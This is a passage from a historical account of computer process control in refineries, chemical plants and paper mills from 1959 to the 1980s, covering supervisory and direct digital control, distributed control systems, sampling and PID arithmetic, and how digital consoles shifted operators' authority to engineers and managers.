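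This is a surprisingly large gain, and it is hard to know how much of it came from the computer. Phister warned his customers that improvements were usually small in percentage terms and difficult to measure, because nobody could know how the plant would have run without the new system. Texaco's engineers had also studied the unit closely to write the equations, and some of what they learned might have helped the operators even without the computer.

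Historians disagree about the start date and the type of unit. Pitt dates the start to March 12, 1959, while McMahon, in *Remembering Simon Ramo, PhD, forefather of modern industrial process control*, gives March 15. The date is still in dispute. McMahon also calls the unit an isomerization unit, which would rearrange molecules without joining them. He is probably wrong about that, because making gasoline from propylene requires joining molecules. The museum and *On Stream Computers*, a 1963 survey by Laspe, an engineer at the computer's manufacturer, both call the process polymerization, which does join them.

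Sources disagree on how many adjustments the computer at Port Arthur made. Pitt gives 19 parameters, while another count lists nine setpoints and five valve outputs. If the second count is right, the computer's role was never purely supervisory, because it also moved five valves itself. It would have done so three years before the trials that engineers usually call the first direct digital control.

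In January 1960 another RW-300 began running Monsanto's ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana. Laspe's description of it is the clearest account of what a supervisory computer did better than a person. The plant made hydrogen and nitrogen from natural gas, steam and air, compressed the mixture from about 20 psi to 5,500 psi, and turned it into ammonia. The compressors limited the plant's output because they were expensive and the designers had bought little spare capacity. Their engines delivered less power in hot weather. The plant's maximum output therefore changed with the outdoor temperature and the condition of the machines.

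An operator could allow for this by raising the flow of gas on a cool night and cutting it back the next afternoon. At best he made these larger changes several times a shift, and the rest of the time he made small corrections to hold temperatures and keep the gas at about three parts hydrogen to one of nitrogen. The computer needed no more information about the weather than he had, but it recalculated the maximum flow every eight minutes, or sixty times in an eight-hour shift, and reset the other flows to match.

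Monsanto's engineers had to write down in advance what the operator used to weigh as he worked. They ranked maximum gas flow first and the ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen second. The program was to hold the methane at its best level only if that did not conflict with either. If a compressor failed, the program was to cut the flow of raw materials immediately. It also had to send the operator a message when conditions were abnormal and keep instrument or computer faults from affecting the process.

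Laspe, whose employer had sold Monsanto the computer, says that it was profitable but gives no amounts because Monsanto kept them confidential. The evidence is a comparison of log sheets by two engineers, Eisenhardt and Williams, who found that temperatures and gas compositions were steadier under the computer than under the "irregular control obtained by even the best operator". This is believable, since the computer made corrections every eight minutes. How much more ammonia the plant made is unknown.

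### Sun Oil's doubts

Most of the people writing about computer control in 1959 worked for companies that sold computers, but Freilich gave more than a page to Sun Oil, a refiner that questioned whether most plants needed a complex on-line computer at all. Sun Oil proposed first to measure the variables that mattered, then to find the equations for the most economic operation, and only then to choose equipment to hold the plant there. A computer might be useful in that last step, but Sun Oil expected an extremely simple mechanism to be enough in many cases.

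Sun Oil wanted computers for experiments. It added extra instruments to a full-size distillation column, which separated two forms of butane at about 200 barrels an hour, and planned to try several computers on it in turn. Once it found the best control method, it would build the simplest device that could do the job and move the computer to another study.

Much of this was sensible. Phister himself thought the equations were the hard part, and Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, found that most of the cost of computer control lay in the mathematical model and the programming. A company that had done the first two of Sun Oil's steps would already have much of the benefit. But the plan depended on the best method staying the same. If prices, raw materials or the plant changed, a company could reprogram a computer but might have to rebuild a special device.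 Choosing a simple mechanism over a computer would not have saved much of the operator's authority either, because either one would set the targets in his place.

Sales were small but grew quickly. Laspe cites a September 1961 count of 63 process control computers and a May 1962 count of 159 sales, 43 of them in chemicals and petroleum. Several of the machines in Laspe's survey only logged data. *Industrial Process Control* (1963) still called joining computers to controls "a costly experiment for most processors". According to Pitt, the United States had 400 process control computers by 1965 and Britain had 54.

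### The computer moves the valves

In a supervisory system, the company paid for a computer and for all the controllers it supervised. Direct digital control was attractive because it removed the controllers. One computer read each sensor in turn, did the controller's calculation, and adjusted the valve.

Monsanto tried direct computer control on a distillation column at its ethylene plant in Texas City. No computer designed for the purpose was available, so the engineers programmed an RW-300 for the job. It took over ten loops, including temperatures, pressures and flows, and read each once a second. Kloch and Schoeffler report that all ten responded at least as well as they had with conventional controllers, and that most were faster and smoother. The engineers attributed this to being able to choose each setting exactly as a separate number in the computer, whereas turning one knob on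 a conventional controller could disturb the effect of another.

ICI went further in 1962, when it installed a Ferranti Argus 200 at its plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire, which made soda ash, an alkali used in glassmaking. Pitt records that the computer had 209 inputs and operated 90 control valves.

Ferranti, the British electrical company that made the Argus, had published a brochure for it in January 1961. The brochure lists much the same steps as Freilich, from calculating guides for the operator to replacing the controllers, and says that a buyer could move "from one to another without the expense of replacing each successive installation". This made the later steps easier to take, because a cautious manager could justify the computer by the advice it gave and would then own a machine that could run the valves with some more wiring and another program. The brochure also says that the operators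 of many processes were already "largely supervisory" because of the conventional controllers.

Some call Monsanto the first to control valves directly by computer, and others say it was ICI. Bennett places Monsanto's trial at Texas City, as do Kloch and Schoeffler, who wrote within two years of it. The ammonia plant at Luling, sometimes confused with the trial site, was an earlier, supervisory project. Kloch and Schoeffler cite a June 1962 article about the trial, so Monsanto had finished at least part of it by then.

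The sources date the Fleetwood installation only by year, and they disagree on which year. Our Computer Heritage's *Delivery List for the Ferranti Poseidon, Hermes, Apollo and Argus computers* (2011), which reproduces the company's own records, gives 1962. The Centre for Computing History's *Ferranti Argus 100* gives 1961 in one place and 1962 in another. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the Fleetwood computer, *Argus 200 process control computer*, describes it as "said to be" the world's first direct digital control system for an industrial process. In Lavington's *Ferranti Ltd. and minicomputers* (2015), former Ferranti engineer John Steele recalls that the installation was experimental and that people in the firm widely believed it was the world's first.

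Nobody has settled which of the two started first. Fleetwood has the better claim to be the first plant that depended on direct digital control, because its computer controlled ninety valves for several years, while the other plant ran only ten loops in a trial. The date the computer left Fleetwood is also uncertain. The museum says it stayed until 1969, but according to the delivery list, ICI moved it to a larger works at Winnington in June 1965.

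ICI was satisfied enough to order six more computers, the smaller Argus 100, in October 1964 for sites around Britain. One ran a new plant at Widnes that made the weedkiller paraquat. It was the only one of these plants designed for computer control from the start. The Centre for Computing History's notes on that machine list finer control, better alarms and a printed record every five minutes, which engineers used to improve the program. The raw materials were expensive, so even a 1% gain in efficiency was worthwhile.

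### Sampling

A pneumatic controller responds to its sensor continuously. A computer that serves many loops takes them in turn, reading each loop's sensor and adjusting its valve. The valve then stays where it is until the loop's next turn, even if the reading changes. This is called sampling, and it can make a good controller unstable if the samples are too far apart.

Suppose the level in a tank is too high, and the controller opens the drain in proportion to the error, by enough to remove a tenth of that error every second. A continuous controller gradually closes the drain as the level falls, and the level settles smoothly. A computer leaves the drain at the same opening until the next sample. With *T* seconds between samples, the error changes from one sample to the next by the rule

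*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1*T*) *e*ₙ

With the controller's settings unchanged, the result depends on how often the computer samples. If it samples every second, 90% of the error remains after each step, so the error dies away smoothly. If it samples every ten seconds, the error is gone in one step. At intervals of fifteen seconds, the level overshoots by half the original error and then swings back. At twenty seconds it swings up and down indefinitely, and at twenty-five each swing is 50% larger than the last. Freilich showed the same effect in a simulated process by lowering the sampling rate while keeping the settings fixed.

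Sampling more often solves the problem, but it requires a faster computer or fewer loops sharing it. This hardly mattered for supervisory control, because targets needed changing only over minutes or hours. Freilich thought in 1959 that the speed needed for direct control would be too expensive for most plants unless engineers found better formulas. In 1964, Kloch and Schoeffler reported general agreement on sampling flows every second, pressures every five seconds and temperatures every ten. A typical plant with 200 loops needed about 150 readings a second, which computers could manage.

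### The incremental formula

At each sample the program has to do what the bellows and restrictions did continuously. With proportional and integral action, the valve position at sample *n* is

*u*ₙ = *u*₀ + *K* [ *e*ₙ + (*T*/*T*ᵢ)(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) ]

where *T* is the time between samples and *T*ᵢ the integral time. The sum over all the past errors takes the place of the integral. Subtract the same expression for the previous sample, and nearly everything cancels:

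Δ*u*ₙ = *K* [ (*e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₋₁) + (*T*/*T*ᵢ) *e*ₙ ]

The incremental formula gives the change in valve position, and the computer has to store only the last error, the setpoint and a few constants for each loop.

Take the steam-heated vessel again, with a setpoint of 150 °C on a scale of 0 to 200, *K* = 2 and *T*ᵢ = 10 minutes. The computer samples every ten seconds, so *T*/*T*ᵢ is 10/600, or 1/60. At the last sample the vessel was at 145 °C, an error of 2.5% of full scale. Now it is at 144, an error of 3%. The formula gives

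Δ*u* = 2 × [ (3 − 2.5) + 3/60 ] = 2 × 0.55 = 1.1%

If the steam valve was 60% open, it should now open to 61.1%, but the computer does not need the 60% figure to make this change. In the design that Kloch and Schoeffler describe, it sends pulses to a stepping motor, which turns one fixed step for each pulse and then holds its position. If a thousand steps take the valve from shut to fully open, the computer sends eleven pulses. If the vessel is still at 144 ten seconds later, the first part of the formula is zero and the second gives 0.1%, so the computer sends one more pulse, and repeats this every ten seconds until the temperature changes. If the temperature has risen to 145, the formula gives about −0.9%, and the motor closes the valve by nine steps.

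The motor's position stored the running total of these changes. If the computer stopped, it sent no more pulses and the valve stayed where it was. If the computer had instead sent the full position as an electrical signal, each valve would have needed its own device to hold the signal between samples, and losing the signal could have driven the valve shut. The incremental form also made it easier to return a loop from manual to computer control, because the next pulses started from wherever the operator had left the valve, so it did not jump.

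Kloch and Schoeffler left out derivative action because it made the loop too sensitive to noise and rounding. The Argus could measure a signal to about 0.1% of full scale. In the example above, with a derivative time of two and a half minutes, a 0.1% flicker in the reading would move the valve by *K* × (*T*ₔ/*T*) × 0.1% = 2 × 15 × 0.1%, or 3%, and move it back at the next sample.

A valve that holds its last position when the computer fails is safer than one that slams shut at random, but nothing is controlling it. If colder feed arrives, the vessel cools, and the steam valve does not open. Engineers had chosen the spring positions in a pneumatic plant for safety, but they had not chosen these last positions. Holding them was fine if the plant was running steadily, but if the computer failed during an upset, some of the valves might be in the worst possible position.

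### One computer for every loop

If a plant has 200 separate controllers and each breaks down once in ten years, the plant has twenty failures a year. Each time, the operator controls one valve by hand while a technician fetches a spare. If a single computer controls all 200 valves, it may fail only twice a year, but each failure leaves the operator with all 200 to look after.

Potential buyers all agreed that the computer had to be at least as reliable as the controllers it replaced. At a conference, Monsanto, Corning Glass and DuPont asked for 99.95% availability, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. Kloch and Schoeffler thought existing computers fell short by a factor of ten. If they meant downtime, those computers were down about forty hours a year.

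Manufacturers built in some safeguards. Ferranti stored the Argus's program in trays of pegs, so that no electrical fault could alter it, and had the computer run a test calculation at regular intervals and raise an alarm if it did not finish correctly. The test could catch some of the faults Phister worried about, where a computer keeps running but makes errors, though it did nothing to keep the plant going when the computer failed.

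The obvious protection was to keep the old controllers as a backup, but this was expensive. After the Texas City trial, the engineers estimated that direct digital control would save $500 to $1,000 per loop on a system of 200 loops, or $100,000 to $200,000 in all, because the plant would not have to buy controllers. The estimate already allowed for the cost of the computer, so a plant that bought a full set of controllers anyway would presumably have spent more than it saved. Smith's complaint that backup cancelled the savings, if anything, understated the problem. A plant could spend less by backing up only the most dangerous or troublesome loops, but it then had to decide in advance which loops its operators could do without.

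These decisions about cost also determined how much manual control the operator kept. With a full set of backup controllers, he kept the old panel and its hand/automatic stations, and the loops stayed in automatic if the computer failed. Some plants could instead fit only a hand station for each valve, which was cheaper. The operator could then still control every valve directly, but if the computer failed, he had no automatic control and far too many valves for one person to handle.

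The cheapest arrangement was to have the operator work through the computer. In Kloch and Schoeffler's design, he could enter setpoints, change a controller's constants, and override the computer altogether, so he could do more from one place than at the old panel. But his station was one of the computer's own input devices, and his typed requests had a lower priority than its scanning of the sensors. If the station was his only route to the valves, he no longer had direct control, because even overriding a loop depended on the computer.

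According to Pitt, the process industries were slow to adopt direct digital control partly because they feared a failure in the main computer and partly because they already had a great deal of working pneumatic and electronic equipment. The method was more successful in the heating and ventilation of large buildings, where a failure was less serious. Some refineries did adopt it. Ferranti's records show that Esso took two Argus 500 computers for direct digital control at its Fawley refinery in August 1970, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed. Dividing the loops among many small computers became the more popular safeguard after 1975, when microprocessors made it affordable.

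A second computer protected production better than a hand station did, since the loops could stay in automatic when the first one failed, but it did not help operators run the plant without computers. International Paper's engineers accepted this limitation at a new mill in Mansfield, Louisiana. Richardson (2011), in *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, recalls that they duplicated the whole computer system, wrote their own operating system for it, and in 1981 opened what he calls the first fully computer-controlled paper mill in the world. They had never planned any manual backup, so the mill shut down if the computers were not running.

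## Microprocessor control and the move from panel to screen

Many plants had avoided direct digital control because one failed computer could leave an operator to manage every valve. In 1975 manufacturers largely resolved this objection by giving each small group of loops its own computer. Over the next fifteen years, screens replaced most of the big instrument panels. Operators could still put a loop in manual, but their commands now passed through a program before reaching the valve.

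### Many small computers

Honeywell began work on a dedicated digital loop controller in 1969 but for several years could not make one cheap or reliable enough. It needed the microprocessor, a single chip that contains a computer's whole processing unit. McMahon identifies the Intel 8080, announced in 1974, as the first microprocessor that could handle several loops at once. But Honeywell seems to have used a different chip. A collector's catalogue, VAXbarn's *Honeywell TDC2000*, lists the processor as a CP1600.

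Honeywell tested its new system, the TDC-2000, in 1975 at sites including Exxon's refinery in Sarnia, Ontario, and a copper smelter in Garfield, Utah. The Japanese firm Yokogawa introduced a similar system, CENTUM, the same year. Honeywell still advertises the TDC-2000 as the world's first distributed control system (DCS), a network of microprocessor controllers that operators run from screens. It admits, however, that other companies also released such systems in 1975.

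Distributing control meant that each failure affected fewer loops. If the 200-loop plant described earlier had 25 controllers with eight loops each, and each controller failed once in five years, the plant would have five failures a year. Each failure would leave the operator with eight loops to look after instead of 200. Old-fashioned separate controllers were still better in this respect, but a competent operator can probably cope with eight loops for an hour.

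By 1983 most manufacturers had adopted this design. *Direct Digital Boiler Control Systems for the Navy Small Boiler Equipment* (1983), a Naval Civil Engineering Laboratory report by a contractor, compared sixteen control systems for the US Navy's small boilers. In most of them, each controller kept its program and settings in its own memory, so it went on working if the screen or the network failed. The contractor gave reliability as the main reason for distributing control.

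### The parts of the TDC-2000

The TDC-2000's basic controller ran eight loops. It read the sensors in turn, calculated each valve position and sent it out, much as the Argus had done for ninety valves at Fleetwood. Engineers could choose calculations from a ready-made library instead of writing their own, and then fill in the settings. They called this configuring the loop.

A shared cable, which Honeywell called the "Data Hiway", carried readings from the controllers to the operator's console and commands in the other direction. On systems of this kind, the device that received a message repeated it back, and the system rejected the message if the two copies differed. Most makers offered a second cable, laid along a different route in case an accident cut the first.

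The console had a screen and a keyboard. It showed a loop's reading, setpoint and valve signal in a layout that imitated the front of a pneumatic or electronic controller, so that operators would need little retraining.

The fourth part was the backup. Honeywell (1968) had offered analog backup stations with its earlier central-computer system. With the TDC-2000, a plant could instead buy one spare digital controller for every eight in use. When a controller failed, the spare copied its settings and took over in less than a second. The Navy's contractor thought this kind of backup was too expensive for most jobs and suggested simple manual stations for the boilers.

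| What failed | What kept working | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The console | All the controllers, at their last setpoints | Use another console, or displays on the controllers if the plant had bought them |
| The data highway | All the controllers, at their last setpoints | Continue on the second cable, if there was one |
| One controller | All the other controllers | Continue on the spare, or use manual stations for the eight loops |
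| The electricity supply | Everything, for as long as the batteries lasted | Find the cause, or shut down in an orderly way |

Makers typically sized the batteries to last at least half an hour. Distributing control gave little protection against faults that all the controllers shared, such as a long power cut or a mistake in their common software.

Instead of manual backup, International Paper's Mansfield mill had eight pairs of computers, each pair running one part of the mill. Richardson wrote the program that switched control from one computer in a pair to the other. A relay that either computer could flip determined which one was in control, and each computer checked it every 20 milliseconds. On the first trial, in the office, the two computers swapped control several times before settling. The working version switched in under a quarter of a second.

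### Motors, pumps and the programmable logic controller

Before building Mansfield's system, Richardson's group asked four of the industry's best-known suppliers, including Honeywell and Foxboro, whether they could provide one. All four said they could not yet, partly because suppliers treated control loops and motors as separate problems. A loop adjusts a valve by degrees, but a pump is either on or off. Engineers usually started and stopped pumps with relays, which are electrically operated switches. They wired hundreds of relays together so that machines would start in the right order and only in the right conditions. Farmer remembers wall-sized relay panels that were hard to understand and maintain.

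Car factories had this problem badly, because a new model could mean rewiring the panels. In 1968 General Motors asked for a programmable replacement, and a small Massachusetts company, Bedford Associates, responded with the Modicon 084. This was an early programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads switches and sensors, works through a list of logical rules, sets its outputs, and starts again many times a second. A rule for a pump might be

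run = (start button *or* already running) *and not* stop button *and* inlet valve open *and* tank level above 10%

When an operator presses the start button, the pump starts only if the inlet valve is open and the tank holds enough liquid. Engineers call these conditions permissives. Relays had enforced permissives for decades, but the PLC let engineers add one by editing a program.

The two kinds of machine soon overlapped. A Texas Instruments model that most buyers used as a PLC had sold the most units of the sixteen systems in the Navy's comparison. At Mansfield, the same computers ran both the loops and the motors.

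### How quickly plants changed over

Honeywell formally unveiled the TDC-2000 in 1976 at a trade show in the Houston Astrodome. At the same show, Taylor was showing MOD III, which added a central display to ordinary electronic controllers. In 1978 Farmer expected Taylor to win customers from Honeywell, because MOD III was easier to use and the TDC-2000 had a "poor human interface". His market prediction was wrong, and within a few years Taylor had replaced MOD III with its own distributed system.

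McMahon's figures for American manufacturers' shipments start in 1981 because the statistical category did not exist before then. Shipments grew by about 12% a year from 1981 to 1989, before adjusting for inflation, although they fell from $519 million in 1982 to $441 million in 1983 and then jumped to $652 million in 1984. They peaked at about $1.5 billion in 1996.

Desborough and Miller, who both worked for Honeywell, report in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002) that the median DCS in American refineries and power plants was seven years old, and that many plants had fifteen-year-old systems. These figures fit a wave of buying in the 1980s followed by years of additions and replacements.

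The control rule changed much less than the hardware. A Honeywell survey of 11,600 controllers at eighteen sites, also cited by Desborough and Miller, found that about 97% still used the proportional, integral and derivative terms of the 1930s. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) attributes this partly to plants replacing each old controller with a digital copy. Engineers already knew how to tune and repair such loops.

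### A manual command, step by step

At a pneumatic station with the loop already in manual, the operator of the steam-heated vessel opened its valve from 60% to 75% by turning a knob until the gauge showed 12 psi.

At a DCS console, the operator calls up the loop, often by pressing one key for the controller and another for the loop. He then presses the key for manual. The controller stops calculating new valve positions and holds the output at 60%, so he does not have to match two pressures before switching. Finally, he enters 75%.

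The console's program checks that the operator may change this loop from this station and sends the command along the highway. The controller's program checks the message for errors and compares the number with any limits in its memory. If both checks pass, it stores 75% as the new output. An output circuit turns that into a current of 16 milliamps (4 + 0.75 × 16), a converter near the valve turns the current into an air pressure of 12 psi, and the valve opens to three quarters.

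All this takes the operator very little time. Richardson says that switching to manual on International Paper's early digital systems was no harder than on an analog controller.

The difference shows when the program alters the operator's command. Suppose an engineer has set an upper limit of 70% that also applies in manual, perhaps because more steam would overload something downstream. The operator enters 75%, but the controller sends 15.2 milliamps, which becomes 11.4 psi, and the valve stops at 70%. He can't open it further from the console unless someone changes the configuration.

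By the early 1980s, manufacturers were selling control systems that could restrict what operators changed. According to one brochure reprinted in the Navy's comparison, the buyer could lock the setpoint and the mode when programming the loop. An operator at that station could then not switch the loop to manual. Another system protected the tuning settings with a password, and a third required operators to log on and blocked their access to selected displays and settings.

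In a DCS's manual mode, the operator chooses the valve position, but two programs have to carry out his choice. Manual mode is therefore not direct control, even when every limit is sensible and the operator never reaches one.

### Routes that avoided the software

Some plants kept a hardwired route to the valve. The American manufacturer Robertshaw built its digital controllers with a manual station that worked even when the digital unit was removed for repair. Other makers sold manual stations separately. Operators with a manual station could still control that valve directly, but whether they had one depended largely on what their company had been willing to pay for.

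Outdoors, many handwheels and bypasses stayed in place. In 2008 Nimmo listed large valves that people still had to turn, machines they had to start by hand, and safety equipment they had to inspect during start-up. Some of this work was too difficult or expensive to automate.

Safety rules kept other equipment separate from the computer controls. A recovery boiler in a paper mill burns waste liquor over a bed of molten chemicals, and it can explode if water gets in. International Paper's engineers showed in a simulation that their computers could run both the boiler's combustion and its burner safety system. Industry codes required the two to be independent, so the company left the safety system off the computers.

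### The panel and the console

The old panel took up a wall. Nimmo describes an operator handling a small disturbance from one section of it, and a larger one by walking up and down. In a serious upset, other operators and supervisors came to the panel and divided the controls according to what each knew best. If someone had to go outside to check a pump, a colleague took over that section. Experienced operators could recognise trouble from the shape of a line on the pen charts, often early enough to prevent it.

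The DCS gave operators what Nimmo called "a keyhole view of the process". An operator saw only what was on his screens and had to call up the rest. Even with several screens, he found it hard to deal with many things at once. Early systems also handled trends badly, so operators used trends less and became more reactive. Designers tried to make up for the lost overview by adding alarms.

This account rests mainly on one consultant's experience. Manufacturers did try to provide an overview. A system called MICON could show up to 256 loops on one screen, each as a small bar whose length showed how far the loop was from its setpoint. An operator could see at a glance that something was wrong. But the display with the readings, setpoints and outputs held only eight loops, so showing all 256 took 32 screenfuls. The maker recommended three screens for each operator, which let the operator see more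 at once but still left most of the detail out of sight.

Other engineers agreed with Nimmo. Harvey Ivey started as a labourer and operator and later managed control systems at the American electricity company Southern Company. He said in Automation World's *Upgrading That '70s Interface* (2014) that operators had once needed only to glance at a gauge, whereas screens full of numbers required "mental gymnastics". He had also noticed more mistakes over the years. His company worked with its operators to cut about 600 displays to 80, and they could then do most of their daily work from six. At the chemical company BASF, the new displays showed needles and red limit lines on a grey background, rather like the old panel.

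Some operators at International Paper also wanted to keep parts of the panel. Staff for the Mansfield mill visited another of the company's mills, saw operators sitting at terminals, and insisted that their own operators should stand. They also asked for a separate button for each loop, lit green when the loop was in automatic and red when it was in manual. The resulting control desk was very long and had screens in it.

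Managers at an earlier mill, in Texarkana, seemed worried that a seated operator might fall asleep, the same worry that lay behind Ardeer's one-legged stool nearly a century before. Once the operators saw how little they had to do by hand, some pulled up high chairs and pressed the buttons with pointer sticks.

The Texarkana operators also noticed that the two computers' screens showed slightly different readings, because each computer had its own input circuits. They asked which was correct. The engineers changed the program so that the standby screen copied the active computer's numbers. This ended the complaints but removed a rough check on the input circuits, since a drifting circuit would no longer make the screens disagree.

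### Loops per operator

In 1978 Farmer forecast that operators would have to control more loops. With panels, companies tended to divide the work by location, because each unit's instruments were in its own control house. With consoles, they could give one operator several related units, wherever those units were, which Farmer thought would improve coordination. He also thought operators' capability had already replaced equipment as the limit on how many loops one person could run.

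The direction of the forecast looks right. The Navy's contractor expected to need fewer operators once several boilers shared a console. Ivey says companies made each operator accountable for more equipment. Richardson recalls that when an early computer failed at an International Paper mill, the mill had to bring in an extra operator until an engineer arrived to restart the computer.

It is much less clear how far the number rose, because measured figures for loops per operator are hard to find. A MICON console could display up to 256 loops, but the number an operator was asked to run may have been very different. The available counts are for control engineers, who maintain the loops but do not run the plant. Desborough and Miller put the typical engineer's load at 200 to 400 loops, and *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) puts it at 400 to 500. The engineers'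 load may have grown too, but two estimates from different sources are weak evidence of a trend, and engineers' loads are a poor guide to operators' loads.

Farmer also wrote in 1978 that some plants could run without their computers only if "a large quantity of well-trained operators were suddenly available". These plants were still a small part of the industry, but he expected such dependence to become widespread in the 1980s. If a company had cut its shift crews to the size the console required, it no longer had enough people to run the plant by hand, even where the hand stations were still on the wall.

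### Loops left in manual

Surveys since the 1990s have found that a large minority of control loops were not in automatic, which suggests that digital control did not turn operators into spectators.

| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ender (1993), as reported by Nash | Projects at hundreds of plants | More than 30% of controllers in manual |
| Desborough and Miller | 26,000 controllers in many industries | 36% in manual, or with the output stuck at a limit |
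| Starr (2015), as reported by *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* | A "typical" plant | 30% in manual, and another 15% with the output out of range |
| Nash | 116 plants | 14% outside their normal mode most of the time, and 5% occasionally |

Desborough and Miller's survey is the most informative of these, but its 36% includes controllers that spent more than 30% of the record either in manual or with their output stuck at a limit, such as a valve already fully open. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that operators had taken "almost thirty percent" of controllers out of automatic. Some of those loops belonged in manual, such as a bypass that the plant used only at start-up. Many others were obsolete or had a problem that prevented automatic operation.

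Poor tuning is one explanation for the rest. David Ender, who ran a control company, reported in 1993 that 65% of controllers were badly tuned, or deliberately detuned to hide another fault. EnTech Control Engineering, a consultancy that audited pulp and paper mills, found that only about 20% of loops made the process steadier in automatic. The other 80% made it more variable, so an operator who switched one of them to manual was probably improving the product.

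EnTech blamed faulty valves for about 30% of the bad loops and tuning for another 30%. When a valve sticks, the controller keeps increasing its signal until the valve jumps too far, and then the cycle repeats in the other direction. Retuning the controller cannot cure the sticking. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the packing around valve stems to stop leaks. Weeks later, operators complained that the loops were sluggish and oscillating, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again.

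It can be hard to tell which fault in a control loop matters. At a refinery in Durban, engineers tested the valves on seven troublesome loops. All seven failed a common standard for sticking and slack, but only three had a valve problem that was limiting the loop. Loops that work well can also deteriorate. *Beyond Retuning* (2026), a paper on pulp and paper mills, attributes this to changes in the process, wear, altered signal filtering and operators' own interventions.

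The remaining explanation is that operators distrust automatic control. Nash (2020) writes in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* that operators often switch a critical loop to manual when it is close to a limit, and commonly say they feel safer in control. Richardson saw something similar with International Paper's supervisory computers. He was "a bit spooked" the first time he watched the setpoint knobs turn by themselves, but he often found operators running those processes by hand. The computers eventually did little except collect data.

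Operators' distrust is hard to separate from the effects of bad equipment, because operators learn from experience which controllers work badly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* advises engineers to look for faulty loops first among those that stay in manual, since operators "quickly lose patience" with controllers that perform poorly. On that view, much of the distrust is well founded. None of the surveys recorded the operator's reason for each switch to manual, so the share due to caution alone is unknown.

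Nash's figure of 14% suggests that manual operation has become less common since 1993. Some decline is likely, because controllers and tuning tools have improved, but the comparison may exaggerate it. Ender was reporting from consulting projects, and plants with control problems are more likely to hire a consultant. Nash runs Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, and his 116 plants were customers who had already paid to find their bad loops. Control Station's *Overall Controller Effectiveness (OCE) Calculator* shows 73.9% for time in normal mode, which would leave about a quarter outside it, though this may be only a sample entry. Rice (2026) gives no percentage for the company's newest data, from nearly 200 plants. *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* reports only that loops which staff believed were fine often turned out to be in the wrong mode,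 stuck at a limit or off target.

Even the lowest of these figures indicates that operators were still intervening. Desborough and Miller write that operators made hundreds of changes to the control system in a shift, including new setpoints, switches to manual and direct changes to valve signals. Operators still had considerable say over when the automatic controller ran, at least where engineers had not locked the mode. The surveys do not show whether operators had kept direct control, because they count a loop as manual both when the operator's command reaches the valve through a hardwired station and when it passes through two programs and a cable.

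## Who could change the controls: workers, engineers and managers

In some digital systems, an engineer could stop an operator from opening a valve past 70%, or from taking a loop out of automatic. A person had chosen these limits, though to the operator they looked like features of the machine. When a program took over part of the operator's job, much of the power he lost went to the people who wrote the program, set its limits and saw its data.

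In *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, Shoshana Zuboff (1981) describes how designers can replace individual judgment with decision rules, leaving the person at the terminal only to work out what the rules imply. Few users know the rules, so they find it hard to dispute the computer's answers, which protects the authority of whoever designed the system. Zuboff asks whether power in companies would shift to those who understood the system.

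Companies had transferred knowledge from workers to managers before they had computers. Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes how the followers of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, timed and recorded workers' movements early in the twentieth century. They turned unspoken know-how into written rules, which managers then took charge of. Monsanto's engineers did much the same at Luling when they wrote down the priorities that operators had weighed in their heads. An operator who disagreed with the ranking then had to persuade an engineer or override the computer.

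### What mill operators could no longer feel

Zuboff spent five years researching *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), according to the Los Angeles Times' review. Her sites included three pulp and paper mills, a bank, an insurer, a drug company and a telephone company. Two of the mills appear in the book as Piney Wood and Tiger Creek.

Before the computers came, mill operators checked the pulp in person, partly by its feel and smell. Zuboff calls this action-centred skill, knowledge that people pick up by doing a job and rarely put into words. She writes that nineteenth-century craft workers held such knowledge in their hands, noses and ears as well as their brains. Managers at the plants she visited called this knowledge the "art" of running the plants.

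At Piney Wood, operators now sat on blue swivel chairs in a carpeted control room, facing screens set in polished oak. They could not touch, smell or hear the pulp from there, though some used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. The work was cleaner and safer, but it required what Zuboff calls intellective skill, the ability to infer from numbers and symbols what is happening in the plant. An engineer quoted in *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, said that operators who saw a dash on the screen had to picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

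Many workers told Zuboff that at first they felt frustrated, vulnerable and out of control, and did not trust the data. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, another review, repeats two comparisons from her interviews, both of which put another person, not a machine, at the controls. One worker said it was like driving with the lights out while someone else pushed the accelerator. Another felt he was on a powerful horse with someone behind him holding the reins.

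Operators who no longer handled the pulp were also in a weaker position to argue with engineers. An operator who had just handled the pulp had his own evidence and could tell an engineer that a reading was wrong. In the new control room, nearly all of an operator's evidence came from sensors and programs that other people had chosen.

### Tiger Creek's cost data

Zuboff did not think computers had to take power from operators. In her terms, a computer automates when it does a task that a person used to do. It also "informates", a word she coined, when it records the work as information that people can read and learn from. (The distinction is less sharp than she makes it, since pneumatic panels had produced pen charts for decades.) A company can automate a plant and ignore the information, or it can give the information to operators and train them to use it.

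Tiger Creek briefly gave workers on the production line access to a computer system, the ETS, that showed them the same costs and prices their managers saw. Operators had previously known that one way of running the process was probably cheaper than another, and the ETS let them check. They used it to change how they ran the process, and the changes were very profitable.

Managers reportedly responded by cutting off the workers' access, though the passages that Burton-Jones reproduces in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* suggest that managers took over the operators' work on the ETS. One worker said that managers were less secure in their jobs than operators, who had a union, and took over this work because they needed something to show for themselves. Zuboff's explanation is that managers' authority depended on a visible difference between them and their subordinates. If operators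 could find savings by themselves, it was harder to explain why managers were needed.

This is a worker's view of his managers' motives, and he may have been unfair to them. Zuboff also mentions a more mundane reason for companies to neglect what operators might learn. Managers often had to justify a computer's cost by the labour it would replace, and it was much harder to put a figure in the budget for discoveries operators had not yet made.

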